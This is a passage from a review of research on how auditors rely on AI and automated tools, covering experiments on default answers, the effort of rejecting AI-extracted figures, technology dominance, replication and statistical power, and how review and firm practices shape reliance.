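These rates imply a d′ of 0.43 for advice and 0.48 for the tie-break, so the tie-break is hardly better at separating right outputs from wrong ones. It mostly makes the final decision follow the AI more often, which raises accuracy because the AI was usually right. Per 100 decisions, it gains about eight correct answers where the AI is right and loses about three where the AI is wrong. It would therefore do more harm than good if following a wrong output were more than about three times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

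The procedure also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. For the 1,089 flags in the earlier ledger example, that would be 240 to 534 extra judgments. Writing down a first judgment, at two minutes per flag, would alone add 36 hours. A firm would probably have to limit both steps to entries that could be material.

### When last year's answer is already in the box

Software often fills in a default, an answer that stands unless the auditor changes it. Bonner and Majors (2025), in *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors’ Risk Assessment Accuracy*, studied defaults that came from the previous year's workpaper, not from a model. In their study, 111 audit staff with an average of 14 months' experience rated 19 risk factors for a client on a scale from 1 to 5. Since the previous year, eight of the risks had risen, six had fallen and five had stayed the same.

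Half the auditors received a workpaper that already contained last year's ratings and evidence. The rest received a blank one and could look up last year's ratings and evidence in a separate file. Half of each group also read guidance in which the firm asked them to concentrate on whether each risk had risen, fallen or stayed the same, without worrying about the exact number. The firm explained that correctly raising a rating makes the team more likely to catch misstatements, and correctly lowering one saves hours.

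| Workpaper | Changed risks rated in the right direction (of 14) | Unchanged risks given the same rating (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Filled in | 7.39 | 4.57 |
| Filled in, with guidance | 9.26 | 4.48 |
| Blank | 9.82 | 3.14 |
| Blank, with guidance | 10.11 | 3.89 |

Without guidance, auditors with filled-in workpapers caught 2.43 fewer changes than those with blank ones (p < 0.001), which replicates a 2018 experiment by Bonner, Majors and Ritter. The guidance helped auditors with filled-in workpapers catch 1.87 more changes (one-tailed p = 0.006, or about 0.01 two-tailed).

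Because the case included both right and wrong defaults, it can show calibration. With the guidance, auditors corrected 66% of the outdated ratings, compared with 53% without it, and kept about as many of the ratings that were still right (90% compared with 91%). Their reliance was better calibrated, but they were relying on a colleague's old ratings rather than an algorithm's output. If a model had filled in the ratings, auditors' opinions of the model might have weakened or strengthened the default's effect.

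The data cannot establish Bonner and Majors' conclusion that the guidance entirely removes the harm from filled-in workpapers. Among auditors who received the guidance, those with filled-in workpapers still caught 0.85 fewer changes than those with blank ones. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from 0.6 more to 2.3 fewer, so much of the original gap could remain. The interaction, which tests whether the guidance narrowed the gap, has a one-tailed p of 0.063 (about 0.13 two-tailed).

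The guidance addressed three possible reasons for keeping a default. Auditors may think the firm endorses it, expect to regret wrongly changing it more than wrongly keeping it, or want to avoid the effort of choosing a new number. Follow-up analyses gave some support to the first and third reasons and none to the second. The guidance combined all its elements in one text, so the experiment can't show which ones a firm needs. Being specific may be important, because in the 2018 experiment a general reminder to be skeptical did not help, with or without an example from the task.

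A blank workpaper is not always safer than a filled-in one. In the experiment, auditors with a blank workpaper caught 17 percentage points more of the changed risks, but they also gave a new rating to 29 points more of the unchanged ones. If both errors matter equally, the filled-in version produces more correct ratings unless more than about 62% of the risks have changed. In the experiment 74% had changed, which is probably far more than at most clients. The threshold would be lower for a firm that considers missing a change worse than changing a rating unnecessarily.

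### How the output appears on the screen

An output's position can matter even when the auditor doesn't have to record a judgment. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of consumer reviews influenced readers most when the summaries came first and were negative. When people had already read the reviews, the summary often did not change their opinion. An audit tool could show the invoice above the risk score, which would add almost no time. But the auditor could still look at the score first, and reducing the score's influence helps only if the score is worse than the auditor's own judgment.

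The label on an output can change how people check it. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 Greek teachers saw a student's work with a wrong grade, labeled as coming from either an AI or another teacher. Teachers corrected overly harsh grades less often if they thought an AI had given them, but the label made little difference when the grade was too lenient. Younger teachers and those confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade.

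Auditors might likewise accept a tool's harsh view of a client too readily. The Heartland seniors did the reverse, but management was confidently arguing for a different number, whereas nobody was defending the grade the teachers were correcting. A firm therefore can't assume that an "AI" label will always push auditors in the same direction.

A tool that looks sophisticated can also bias auditors through a halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality spreads to others. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* reports an experiment that found this effect. The effect disappeared when a supervisor expressed concern that auditors had been missing signs of misstatement.

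Some displays give auditors a reason to rely on one output more than another. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), seeing the AI's confidence helped people follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. A feature based on human feedback left their calibration about the same.

### The effort of disagreeing

Auditors do a lot of vouching, which means checking a recorded amount against a source document such as an invoice. If software extracts the amount from the document, the auditor only has to confirm it. The auditor can usually accept the figure with one click, but rejecting it may mean finding and typing the right one.

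In *Bias in the Loop* (*Harvard Data Science Review*, 2026), Beck, Eckman and colleagues tested a very similar task with 2,784 people recruited online. Participants checked greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves, with errors modelled on those of real systems.

Each person checked ten figures. The researchers randomly varied three things, which gave eight groups:

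- Some people had to type the correct value when they rejected a figure, while others only had to mark it as wrong.
- The first three figures were either all right or all wrong.
- Some people could win a bonus of £0.75 for finishing in the most accurate 10%.

Only the last seven figures counted towards the results, and four of those were wrong. People who had to type a correction rejected fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones. Neither the bonus nor the accuracy of the first three figures made a meaningful difference.

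However, the typing requirement did not make people less accurate overall. The 2025 preprint by Beck and colleagues reports 68% accuracy with the requirement and 66% without it (p = 0.028), and no difference after the researchers controlled for personal characteristics. People who had to type rejected fewer correct figures, which offset the errors they missed. The requirement seems to have made people more willing to accept any figure, without making them better or worse at telling correct figures from wrong ones. That would still make vouching worse if a missed error does far more harm than an unnecessary second look.

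People's attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than anything else the researchers measured. About 1,230 participants had completed a survey on AI a week earlier, and those with less favourable views were more accurate. They caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. When four figures in seven are wrong, a general tendency to reject raises accuracy. With a tool that is right 90% of the time, the same tendency could lower it, so the result doesn't show that a firm's most skeptical staff would be best at checking a good tool.

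People caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required applying a reporting rule to see the problem. In vouching, a comparable error would be an amount that matches the invoice exactly but belongs in the next financial year. Auditors would probably catch more of these errors because they know the rules better than the participants did, but a faster way to compare digits would not help them with that.

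The experiment has other limits as evidence about auditors. The participants had no client, budget or reviewer, and each worked through only ten tables. Auditors might be more willing to type a correction if they expect a manager to check the work, and less willing after two hundred invoices in a day. The experiment also had no group that extracted the figures without suggestions, so the results don't show whether the AI's figures helped or hindered people overall.

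Beck and colleagues suggest that one group could judge the figures and another could correct those the first group rejects. They leave open whether loan officers, for example, would accept more AI recommendations if rejecting them required extra documentation. Experiments by Jones and colleagues on requiring justification only for disagreement suggest that auditors might. A firm could instead make accepting and rejecting take equal effort. The auditor would accept an extracted amount by clicking where it appears in the invoice, and reject it by clicking the amount that should replace it. Either click would also document the check.

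### Aids that involve the auditor and aids that take over

A tool can also ask the auditor questions before giving an answer. Eining, Jones and Loebbecke (1997), in *Reliance on Decision Aids*, compared four ways of assessing the risk of management fraud. Some auditors used an expert system (a program that applies specialists' rules) designed to engage the user. Others used a checklist, a statistical model that only suggested an assessment, or no aid.

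Auditors with the expert system distinguished between levels of fraud risk better than those with the statistical model, and they chose more consistent audit actions afterwards. Those with the statistical model distinguished between risk levels better than those with a checklist or no aid. The abstract gives no figures for these differences.

The result suggests that a tool's design can matter as well as its answer. But if the expert system's assessments were good, auditors could have become better at telling risky clients from safe ones just by following them more often, without getting better at recognizing when the system was wrong.

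Arnold and Sutton's 1998 theory of technology dominance tries to explain when an aid supports professional judgment and when it displaces it. According to the theory, inexperienced people rely on aids more. Experienced people rely on an aid more when the task is complex, the aid is familiar, and it works through the problem as they think an expert would. This fits the reluctance of the Heartland seniors, few of whom had used an AI system on an audit.

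People can rely on an aid without being dominated by it. Under the theory, experts who rely on an aid should make better decisions, because they can question its answer and contribute their own knowledge. Novices are at risk because they may supply poor inputs and can't tell whether the answer is reasonable. The theory also predicts that with long use of an aid, individuals lose skills or never develop them, and the profession's knowledge stops growing.

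In *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance*, Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2022) give an account of how this happens. Novices put their effort into operating the system instead of thinking about the decision, and they come to believe they know things they have only looked up. Restrictive systems, which lead the user through fixed steps, make this worse. Experts can lose skill too if the system lets them stop taking part in the decision whenever they trust it.

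Several studies that Sutton and colleagues review fit this account. Arnold and colleagues found that an aid for bankruptcy decisions made novices more biased and experts less so. Seow had novices assess a company's internal controls. Those who had to answer questions about a fixed list of controls missed more of the weaknesses the list left out than those who wrote down strengths and weaknesses freely. Dowling and colleagues found that audit seniors from firms with highly restrictive systems were worse at identifying risks by hand. This last finding is weaker evidence of lost skill, because firms that choose restrictive systems may also hire or train people differently.

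The theory is better supported for novices than for experts, as Sutton and colleagues acknowledge. They attribute the more questionable recent results for experts to systems that were not collaborative enough. They may be right, but researchers can explain away almost any failure this way unless they define "collaborative" before an experiment. The theory also doesn't show that slower work is the answer. Sutton and colleagues consider it unacceptable, in professions that depend on efficiency, to slow systems down just so that users think more.

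### One flagged payment, screen by screen

In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people make a prediction and rate their confidence, see the AI's prediction with an explanation, pick out the features the AI highlighted, and then decide. An audit firm could adapt this sequence, and the table applies a similar one to the $49,500 Sunday-night payment.

| Screen | What the auditor sees and does | Evidence for this step |
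|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sees the payment and its documents but no score. Records "looks proper" or "needs follow-up", with a short reason. | Some, from people outside auditing (Agudo and colleagues and the experiments they describe). A first judgment can also make people reject right outputs. |
| 2 | Sees the score of 80, how often such flags are right, and the features behind the score. | Some for displaying confidence, from outside auditing (*Engaging with AI*). Little for listing features. |
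| 3 | Chooses "follow up" or "clear". Neither option is selected in advance. | An experiment with auditors, but on last year's ratings, where blank boxes also caused errors (Bonner and Majors). |
| 4 | Attaches one document from outside the tool, whichever option they chose. | Indirect. Extra work for one answer discourages that answer (Beck and colleagues), but nobody appears to have tested equal work for both. |
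| 5 | If the first judgment and the flag disagree, a second auditor completes screen 1 independently and breaks the tie. | A simulation with data from outside auditing (Berger and colleagues). |

Screen 1 works only if the auditor can't guess that the payment was flagged. The firm would have to mix flagged entries with unflagged ones, which adds work but could also help the team find misstatements the tool missed.

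Suppose the senior finds the second manager's email approving the payment and records "looks proper". The score of 80 then appears, and the senior still chooses "clear" and attaches the email. Because the first judgment and the flag disagree, a second auditor reviews the same documents without seeing the score. If that auditor also finds the payment proper, the team clears it; otherwise, the senior asks the client about it.

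The tie-break suits flags better than most other outputs. Following a wrong flag wastes perhaps an hour, while dismissing a correct one could leave a misstatement in the accounts, so it is reasonable for the procedure to favor the tool. When an unflagged entry looks suspicious to the senior, wrongly trusting the tool is the more serious error, so the senior should investigate without waiting for a second opinion.

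No published experiment appears to have tested these steps together, and they could interfere with one another. For example, a senior who has written "looks proper" on the first screen may read the second mainly to find reasons to keep that answer.

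## Which effects have been replicated

An experiment with a few dozen auditors in each group can produce a large difference by chance. Researchers usually guard against this by repeating the experiment, but they use "replicate" to mean several things, some of which offer more protection than others.

### What counts as a replication

In a direct replication, researchers repeat the original procedure as closely as they can with new participants. If another team gave the Heartland case, word for word, to new audit seniors and got the same result, luck would be an unlikely explanation for the first result.

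A conceptual replication tests the same idea with a different case, measure or kind of participant. If it succeeds, that suggests the idea holds beyond the invented client in the original study. A failed replication is harder to interpret, because the original effect may have been a fluke or the new case may not trigger it.

Researchers can also repeat an experiment within one paper. This reduces the risk of a chance result, but the second experiment usually shares the first one's assumptions, and papers are easier to publish when their experiments agree. The replication that Ulla and Commerford report for their result on learning algorithms is a second experiment in the same paper, with online participants instead of auditors and a different measure of reliance.

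Reproducibility is different from replication. Krähmer, Schächtele and Auspurg, in *Code sharing and reproducibility in survey-based social research*, define it as getting the original results by applying the original analyses to the original data. Checking it can't show how new auditors would behave, but it can expose mistakes in the calculations. For example, Commerford and Holman give a t-value of 1.12 in their text and 1.17 in a table for the same comparison. The published averages imply about 1.11, so the table is probably wrong, but the difference doesn't affect any conclusions.

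### The record for each intervention

The table counts experiments with practising auditors and treats researchers who share an author as one team. The counts are minimums.

| Intervention | Auditor experiments | Teams | Result | Wrong outputs included? | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining the tool's method or assumptions | 2 | 2 | One uncertain rise in reliance, one null result | No | Not confirmed |
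| Stating past reliability | 1 | 1 | More reliance | No | None |
| Describing the tool as one that learns | 1 | 1 | More reliance under high uncertainty | No | Within one paper, with non-auditors |
| Choosing an input | 2 | 1 | No overall effect in the warranty case | Not in the warranty case | No independent test |
| Building the charts | 1 | 1 | More follow-up testing | No | None |
| Memo with inherited charts | 1 | 1 | Red flag raised more often, no clear effect on testing | No | None |
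| Justification, pay or feedback with a decision aid | 1 | 1 | Little benefit once auditors had the aid | Measured overall performance | Conceptual, by another team (justification only) |
| Growth mindset under inspection risk | 1 | 1 | More reliance | No | None |
| Telling reviewers that effort is not quality | 1 | 1 | Analytics rated as highly as traditional work | No | None |
| Listing a test's weaknesses | 1 | 1 | Less reliance on a weak test | Only a weak test | None |
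| Counterarguing mindset | 1 | 1 | Smaller loss of skepticism | Measured skepticism only | None |
| Writing about a professional strength | 2 | 1 | More weight on AI-reliant advice | No | Within one paper |
| General reminder to be skeptical of last year's ratings | 1 | 1 | No improvement | Yes | None |
| Specific guidance on last year's ratings | 1 | 1 | More outdated ratings corrected | Yes | None for the guidance |
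| Expert system that engages the auditor | 1 | 1 | Better separation of fraud risk levels | Not tested separately | None |
| General warning about AI errors, or judging before seeing the output | 0 | 0 | | | Not tested on auditors |

No intervention in the table appears to have a published direct replication. Only one result has support from a second team, and it is discouraging. Ashton found that having to justify every decision helped people who worked unaided but not those with a decision aid, and Jones and colleagues also found this eleven years later.

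Researchers have also tested explanations a second time, but did not confirm Commerford and Holman's result. Watson found no significant effect from describing an AI tool's process. That study had too little statistical power to refute the earlier result, but the evidence for that result was already weak.

The guidance on last year's ratings is better supported than most because Bonner and Majors replicated the 2018 finding about filled-in workpapers before testing the guidance. However, two of the researchers worked on both experiments, so the replication was not independent, and they have tested the successful guidance only once.

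Studies in different rows also share authors. Commerford co-wrote the Heartland, insurance and learning-algorithm studies and, according to NHH, *Control Issues*. Holmstrom co-wrote *Control Issues* and the earlier warranty experiment. The insurance and learning-algorithm studies both recruited auditors largely through the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body whose staff forwarded the researchers' invitation to audit firms. Reusing a measure and a source of participants makes results easier to compare, but these studies share a weakness if the size of a proposed adjustment is a poor measure of reliance or if the auditors who answer such invitations are unusual.

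### Algorithm aversion, tested again

The insurance experiment is the closest to a replication of the Heartland result. It also compared identical evidence from people and from an AI system, but with managers instead of seniors and an insurer instead of a bank. Both cases involved a $28 million dispute, so their results can be compared.

| Comparison | Human minus AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
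| Heartland, less structured client process | $2.2m | −$2.1m to $6.5m |
| Heartland, more structured client process | $8.6m | $3.9m to $13.3m |
| Insurance, brief memo | $6.4m | $0.2m to $12.7m |
| Insurance, specific memo | −$0.9m | −$6.8m to $5.0m |

*Gap in mean proposed adjustment, with intervals calculated from the published figures.*

Auditors clearly favoured the human specialists in two of the four comparisons. Weighting each gap by its precision gives an average of $4.2 million, or 15% of the disputed amount, with an interval from $1.7 million to $6.7 million. This assumes that the true gap is the same in all four comparisons, which is doubtful because the results differ more than chance would usually produce (p of about 0.05). Allowing the true gap to vary between settings barely changes the average but widens the interval to roughly zero to $8.3 million. Some aversion is therefore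 likely in cases like these, but it is probably much smaller than the $8.6 million gap that made the Heartland study well known.

Support from a separate team is less direct. In experiments by Peecher and colleagues, the auditors who discounted AI-reliant advice had just written about their weakest skill, so the result doesn't show how auditors normally react. The researchers suggest in their article for the Illinois CPA Society that apparent algorithm aversion may be self-protection. Peters found that auditors questioned an automated tool's work less than a colleague's, which rules out a general claim that auditors distrust machines.

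Outside auditing, several studies find that people have no aversion to algorithms or prefer them. In the house-price experiment by Aghazadeh and colleagues, people applying for a loan relied more on an algorithm than on an estate agent when they had no accuracy figure. One of the researchers, Ulla, also worked on the Heartland study.

Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked people online to judge whether five answers to economic questions were correct. Some participants read that human economists had written the answers, and others read that AI chatbots had. Participants did not systematically favour the answers attributed to economists, whether the questions were objective or subjective. But judging an answer is easier than using it to challenge a client, and failing to detect aversion does not prove there is none.

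### Whether familiarity has changed the result

Auditors have become more familiar with AI. Only 4% of the Heartland participants had worked with an AI system on an audit, while 18% of the insurance participants had used one. *Human validation essential as practitioners embrace AI* (McNamara, 2026) reports a survey of more than 1,000 audit and accounting professionals in which 66% said AI was part of their firm's strategy, in wide use or at least in a pilot project. Caseware, which sells audit software, commissioned the survey. The three figures come from different questions put to different groups, so they show the direction of change but not its rate.

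A change in attitudes toward algorithms is harder to establish. According to Antoniou's review, early studies mostly found aversion and later ones had mixed results, which might suggest that people are getting used to algorithms. But in two 2019 studies that the review cites, Logg and colleagues found a preference for algorithms and Castelo and colleagues found aversion. Differences between tasks could explain these conflicting results without any change over time.

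Commerford and Holman tested whether experience with AI changed their pattern of results and found no significant difference. But they had only 18 experienced managers across four groups, so they were unlikely to detect one.

An experiment described by the Wisconsin School of Business offers more direct evidence that familiarity matters, though it tested company managers instead of auditors. Some managers read that their company used human specialists for its own financial reporting, and others read that it used an AI system. They then saw the auditors' estimate of a patent's value, which came from either a person or an AI system. Managers who had read that their company used AI relied more on the estimate when it came from an AI system than when it came from a person.

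Running the Heartland case again today would help, but a null result could mean that the original effect was partly luck or that auditors have changed. Researchers could separate these explanations better by first giving some randomly chosen auditors several weeks of experience with an AI system.

### What two dozen auditors per group can show

Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will detect a real effect. It depends on the number of participants and on the standardized effect, d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers.

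In the insurance case, the specific memo raised adjustments by $3.90 million among managers who thought the estimate came from the AI system. The t-value was 1.30, with 23 managers in one group and 28 in the other:

d = t × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) = 1.30 × √(1/23 + 1/28) = 0.366

The number of people needed in each group is then approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 2 × 7.84 / 0.134 = 117

A two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power would need about 468 managers across all four groups, nearly five times as many as took part. Researchers would need about 940 managers to test the interaction, which they would have to do to show that detail raises reliance on the system by $3.90 million and has no effect on reliance on people.

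If the true effect is $3.90 million, an experiment of the original size would detect it only about one time in four. With groups of 23 and 28 managers, a difference has to reach about $6 million to be significant, so any significant estimate would be too large. Journals that prefer significant results will therefore tend to publish exaggerated estimates.

By the same calculation, 23 auditors per group are enough to detect the $8.6 million Heartland gap (d = 0.83), and the study had 43 and 35. But a team that planned a replication around that gap could easily recruit too few auditors, because it would need about 100 per group if the true gap is closer to the $4.2 million average.

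The samples are small because experienced auditors are scarce and busy, and researchers usually reach them through their firms. Students are easier to recruit, but Glover and colleagues found that their weakness prompt changed the judgments of audit seniors and not those of graduate students, so a large student sample could have given a precise estimate that did not apply to auditors.

The experiments also have strengths that don't depend on sample size. Random assignment let Commerford and Holman compare the effects of identical reasons given by a person and by a system, which no comparison of real audits could do. They also predicted opposite effects for the two sources, and that pattern is less likely to arise by chance than a single difference in the predicted direction.

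### How choices in the analysis affect the evidence

A one-tailed test is reasonable if researchers commit to a direction beforehand and would treat the opposite result as no finding. It also needs fewer participants, about 92 per group instead of 117 in the insurance example. However, Commerford and Holman's theory left some room for choice. They first argue that more thought could either raise or lower reliance, then predict that it will raise reliance on systems and lower reliance on people. A public, dated record of the prediction would let readers confirm that it came before the data.

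Planned contrasts, such as the one in the insurance study, require the same commitment. They have more statistical power because they test one expected pattern instead of every possible difference, but a significant result supports only the pattern as a whole, not a change in any particular group.

Rules for excluding participants varied widely, even among studies that shared authors. In the Heartland study, researchers dropped people who gave wrong answers about the case. In the insurance study, they dropped people mainly for finishing too quickly. In the learning-algorithm study, they dropped auditors who spent too long on one screen and 35 online participants who finished too quickly.

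Sensible rules for excluding participants can give different results. In *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, the Heartland interaction stays significant if the researchers restore the ten people who were wrong only about the source of the evidence, but not if they restore the 18 who were wrong only about the client's process (p = 0.14). Researchers can reduce this problem by fixing the rule in advance, applying it before random assignment where possible, and reporting the results with everyone included, as the Heartland team did.

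Researchers use mediation analysis to explain an effect by testing whether the treatment changes a belief that is correlated with the decision. In both the Heartland and insurance studies, auditors reported the belief after choosing an adjustment, so the decision may have shaped the belief. Such data can show that an explanation is plausible, but not that the belief caused the decision. Peecher and colleagues have stronger evidence for their account because they randomly assigned the exercise meant to relieve auditors' defensiveness, though they still had to infer its effect on auditors' feelings.

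### Replication and preregistration in accounting research

Published papers do not reliably show how often accounting results fail to replicate. Hail, Lang and Leuz (2020), in *Reproducibility in Accounting Research*, surveyed participants at the *Journal of Accounting Research*'s 2019 conference. A majority believed that irreproducible results are common in accounting journals and are a major problem that receives too little attention. Most had encountered the problem in other people's work but not in their own, and had chosen not to pursue publication of their failed attempts.

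These are opinions from one conference, and they don't provide a failure rate. But if researchers rarely publish failed attempts, the lack of a published failure is only weak evidence for any result in the table above. Respondents mainly blamed career and publication incentives and the selective reporting of results. They thought sharing data and code would help, as would stronger incentives to replicate other people's work.

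A summary of the field based only on journal articles would also miss three studies that test algorithm aversion. One is a 2022 working paper on fraud risk by Johanns and Peecher, which Commerford and Holman cite. The other two are master's theses from Rotterdam School of Management, Lausberg's *The influence of auditors’ algorithm aversion on the use of audit-engaged specialists* (2023) and Cai's *Algorithm Aversion in the Audit Setting* (2024).

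A direct replication also requires the full original case materials, and the Heartland and insurance working papers print only the key passages. *Research material sharing in accounting research* describes a planned experiment on whether researchers would share such materials. Published accounting researchers will imagine that a colleague has asked for theirs and say how likely they would be to agree. The scenario will vary whether the sharing is public or private and whether it emphasises control or collaboration.

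Preregistration means recording the hypotheses and analysis plan before seeing the data. Antoniou preregistered the experiment on economic answers, so readers can compare the plan with the null result. In a registered report, reviewers also assess the plan before the researchers collect data, and the journal agrees in principle to publish the study whatever it finds, provided the researchers follow the plan. This gives a null result the same chance of publication as a positive one.

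*Perceived problems, causes, and solutions of finance research reproducibility and replicability* (Hasso, Brosnan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of finance academics, uses the format in a neighbouring field. In auditing, Holmstrom and Peters have chosen it for their experiments on generative AI and motivation. It would suit a replication of the Heartland case even better, because researchers have little reason to recruit a hundred auditors per group to test someone else's idea if only one of the possible results is likely to be published.

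## From single-auditor cases to engagement teams

Even a perfect replication of any of these experiments would show only how auditors behave when they work alone. In a typical case, one auditor spends about 20 minutes reading about a fictional client and a tool, gives an answer, and never hears whether it was right. On a real engagement, that answer would be one step in weeks of work by several people.

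| | Typical experiment | Engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | A description and one output | Software that the team uses for months or years |
| Time | No hours to spend or save | A budget for each area of the audit |
| Client | A written statement of management's view | Managers who argue and supply new evidence |
| Review | None | A manager and a partner |
| Specialists | A memo | Colleagues whom the auditor can question |
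| Record | An answer on a questionnaire | A workpaper that inspectors may read |

### Repeated use and limited hours

An auditor who sees the same warning on every output throughout busy season will probably stop reading it. A senior who has to record a first judgment on several hundred entries may start doing so without much thought. Repetition should therefore weaken interventions that depend on attention or effort, but it should make accuracy figures more useful, because auditors can compare them with what they found when they investigated earlier flags.

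Repetition may also shrink or reverse algorithm aversion. The most direct field evidence is a survey of Danish auditors that van Liempd and Theis ran with Steve Sutton, who co-developed the theory of technology dominance. Van Liempd and Theis (2022) summarise it in a Danish newspaper article, *Digitale beslutningsværktøjer i videnbrancher kan føre til teknologidominans*, and NHH lists the full study as a 2024 article in *Accounting Horizons*. Respondents ranged from assistants to partners, at firms of all sizes. They tended to rely more on digital decision aids when they were inexperienced and when the task was complex, and heavy users trusted the aids more than light users did.

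This fits the theory, but a survey at one point in time can't show whether use builds trust or whether trusting auditors use the aids more. The respondents also reported their own reliance, and nobody checked whether the aids were right.

A team's time budget limits how much checking an intervention can produce. Suppose each of the 1,089 flags in the earlier ledger example takes 20 minutes to check. Checking them all would take 363 hours, but the team has only 100, enough for 300 flags. If it picks them at random, it will find about 25 of the 90 misstatements among the flags. If it starts with the 100 flags that the tool marks as high-confidence, it will find 60 misstatements in those and about six more in the other 200 it checks.

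A prompt that makes auditors want to check more doesn't give them more hours, so its effect should shrink under a tight budget, while information about which outputs to check first should become more valuable. Experiments offer little evidence on either prediction. In the study of inherited charts, auditors knew the work was about to go over budget, and those who had helped develop the charts still asked for more testing. But they did not have to do the testing or explain the extra hours to anyone.

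### A client who argues back

Heartland's management stated its preference in writing and did not press the auditors further. A real finance director might ask how the AI system graded the loans, produce newer appraisals and call the partner. That pressure should make explanations more important, because auditors need reasons they can repeat to management, and should weaken interventions that only raise an auditor's private confidence in a tool. Such an intervention could raise the senior's proposed adjustment by $4 million without changing the published accounts, if the partner then concedes the $4 million in negotiation.

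Clients may resist AI evidence less than auditors expect. *Are Financial Managers Ready to Act on AI Audit Data?* (Wisconsin School of Business, 2026) gives figures for the patent experiment with 115 company financial executives. Even those who read that their company used only human specialists found the audit firm's valuation about equally reasonable whether it came from an AI system or a human specialist. Those who read that their company used AI preferred the AI system's figure, a preference worth about $1.05 million in the patent's value.

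The Heartland seniors, by contrast, thought management would be harder to persuade with the system's evidence. Telling seniors how executives responded might reduce their aversion, but nobody appears to have tried it. The executives made their decision without meeting an auditor, so the experiment does not show whether an auditor or an executive would prevail in a disagreement.

Bloomberg Law's *Finance Executives Set High Bar as Outside Auditors Turn to AI* (2026) reports a survey in which finance leaders expected auditors to explain better how they reach their findings. Half thought AI had improved their latest audit, although a client may call an audit better because it was quicker or less trouble.

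### Review and consultation

Review by managers and partners should make most interventions' effects smaller in teams than in single-auditor experiments. Suppose a senior, a manager and a partner each independently catch 40% of a tool's errors. Then about 22% of the errors (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) reach the accounts. If an intervention raises the senior's rate to 60%, the share falls to about 14% (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6). A gain of 20 percentage points in an experiment with seniors therefore becomes a gain of about seven points for the team. The team's gain disappears if the manager and partner know the senior has extra help and check less carefully, so that each catches only about 27% of the errors.

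Reviewers are unlikely to catch errors independently of one another, since they read the same workpaper and learned the job in the same firm. Suppose half of the errors are visible on the page, such as a wrong date, and each person catches 80% of those. The other half come from the model's training data, and nobody on the team can see them. Each person then catches 40% of all errors, but at least half of all errors reach the accounts, however many people review the workpaper.

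In that case, making the senior more careful barely reduces the share of errors that reach the accounts, because the manager and partner already catch most of what the senior misses. If the firm instead gave one of them a way to find half of the hidden errors, that share would fall to about 25%. A specific warning from the people who tested the tool could do this. An experiment with seniors alone can't show which kind of error an intervention helps them catch unless the researchers plant both kinds.

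A reviewer can also reverse the effect of an intervention. In experiments by Emett and colleagues, reviewers rated analytics lower because the analytics seemed to take less effort. A senior persuaded by training to use an analytic might return to traditional tests after one such review.

On a real audit, an auditor who doubts an output can also consult a specialist. Written explanations should then matter less, because the auditor can ask for a fuller one. Consultation should improve calibration if the specialist can recognise the flaw, but a specialist who used the same tool may repeat its answer. Some auditors may also discount good advice for the wrong reason, as they did in the experiments by Peecher and colleagues when the specialist had relied heavily on AI.

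### What reaches the file

Documentation should strengthen interventions that leave a record, such as written reasons for following an output, because a manager can check whether the senior auditor complied. An auditor can skip a private exercise, such as listing a test's weaknesses, without anyone noticing.

Experiments may give every participant information that would never reach a real auditor. The *Thematic Review* (2025) by the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, examined how the country's six largest audit firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) approve automated tools. The firms held central approval records at the centre, not in individual audit files. Only two firms explicitly listed a tool's limitations in their approval templates. The others said they told users about limitations, where relevant, through training and guidance.

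An auditor could therefore see an approved tool's output on screen, and a reviewer could see it in the file, without an accompanying note on where the tool tends to fail. Accuracy figures and specific warnings should work less well if auditors last saw them in training months earlier.

In March 2026 the FRC announced that it would conduct fewer formal inspections and rely more on firms' own quality systems, according to Board Agenda's *Auditors warned they remain accountable despite use of AI* (2026). The mindset experiment by Cao and colleagues suggests that fear of inspectors pushes some auditors away from analytics and others towards them. If so, both effects should weaken in the UK, though they could persist if firms' internal reviewers are just as strict.

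### What firms know about their own tools

Seethamraju and Hecimovic, in *AI Use in Auditing*, asked how firms deal with automation bias and the loss of skills. They interviewed 14 people, mostly partners and managers at Big 4 firms, for 30 to 90 minutes each. Interviewees said their firms limit AI tools to narrow tasks, train staff to use them, and favour tools whose workings auditors can see. Several thought the risk of automation bias was small because the tools mainly handle mapping and calculation.

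The experiments give reasons to doubt this. Peters found that auditors were less skeptical of an automated tool's work in structured tasks, and even a plain disclosure checklist made experienced auditors more lenient. Auditors may find it easiest to stop checking when tasks are simple.

Firms also generally left the use of AI tools optional, but audit managers who declined to use one had to explain why. The firms treated these explanations as feedback for improving the tool. But a similar rule increased agreement with a decision aid in the experiment by Jones and colleagues, so this one could raise reliance on good and bad tools alike. Seethamraju and Hecimovic acknowledge that the interviewees' view may be optimistic and call for evidence from other people, including clients.

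*Auditing Corporate Disclosures with the Assistance of Task-Specific Artificial Intelligence* (Fabian and Ratzinger-Sakel, 2026) surveyed employees of one Big 4 firm in Germany about a tool that matches disclosure requirements with the text of a company's management report. The employees thought it made their work more effective and efficient, though less so for complex qualitative problems. Their trust in its outputs varied with their role, expertise and involvement in digital projects.

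That variation matters for any intervention, because a message that corrects a distrustful partner may lead a trusting assistant to rely on the tool too much. But these survey responses are opinions about a tool's value, and respondents can't report a missed disclosure they never noticed.

Relying on software may also erode auditors' skills over time. One partner told Seethamraju and Hecimovic that auditors need experience of the manual work they hand to AI. *Auditor judgment in the fourth industrial revolution*, by Samiolo, Spence and Toh, draws on 44 interviews with auditors, regulators and AI software providers. Seethamraju and Hecimovic cite its finding that early-career auditors lose chances to deliberate and make sense of evidence when software takes over low-level tasks. In the Danish survey, auditors were generally positive about how decision aids affect skills, but senior auditors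 and light users were considerably more negative.

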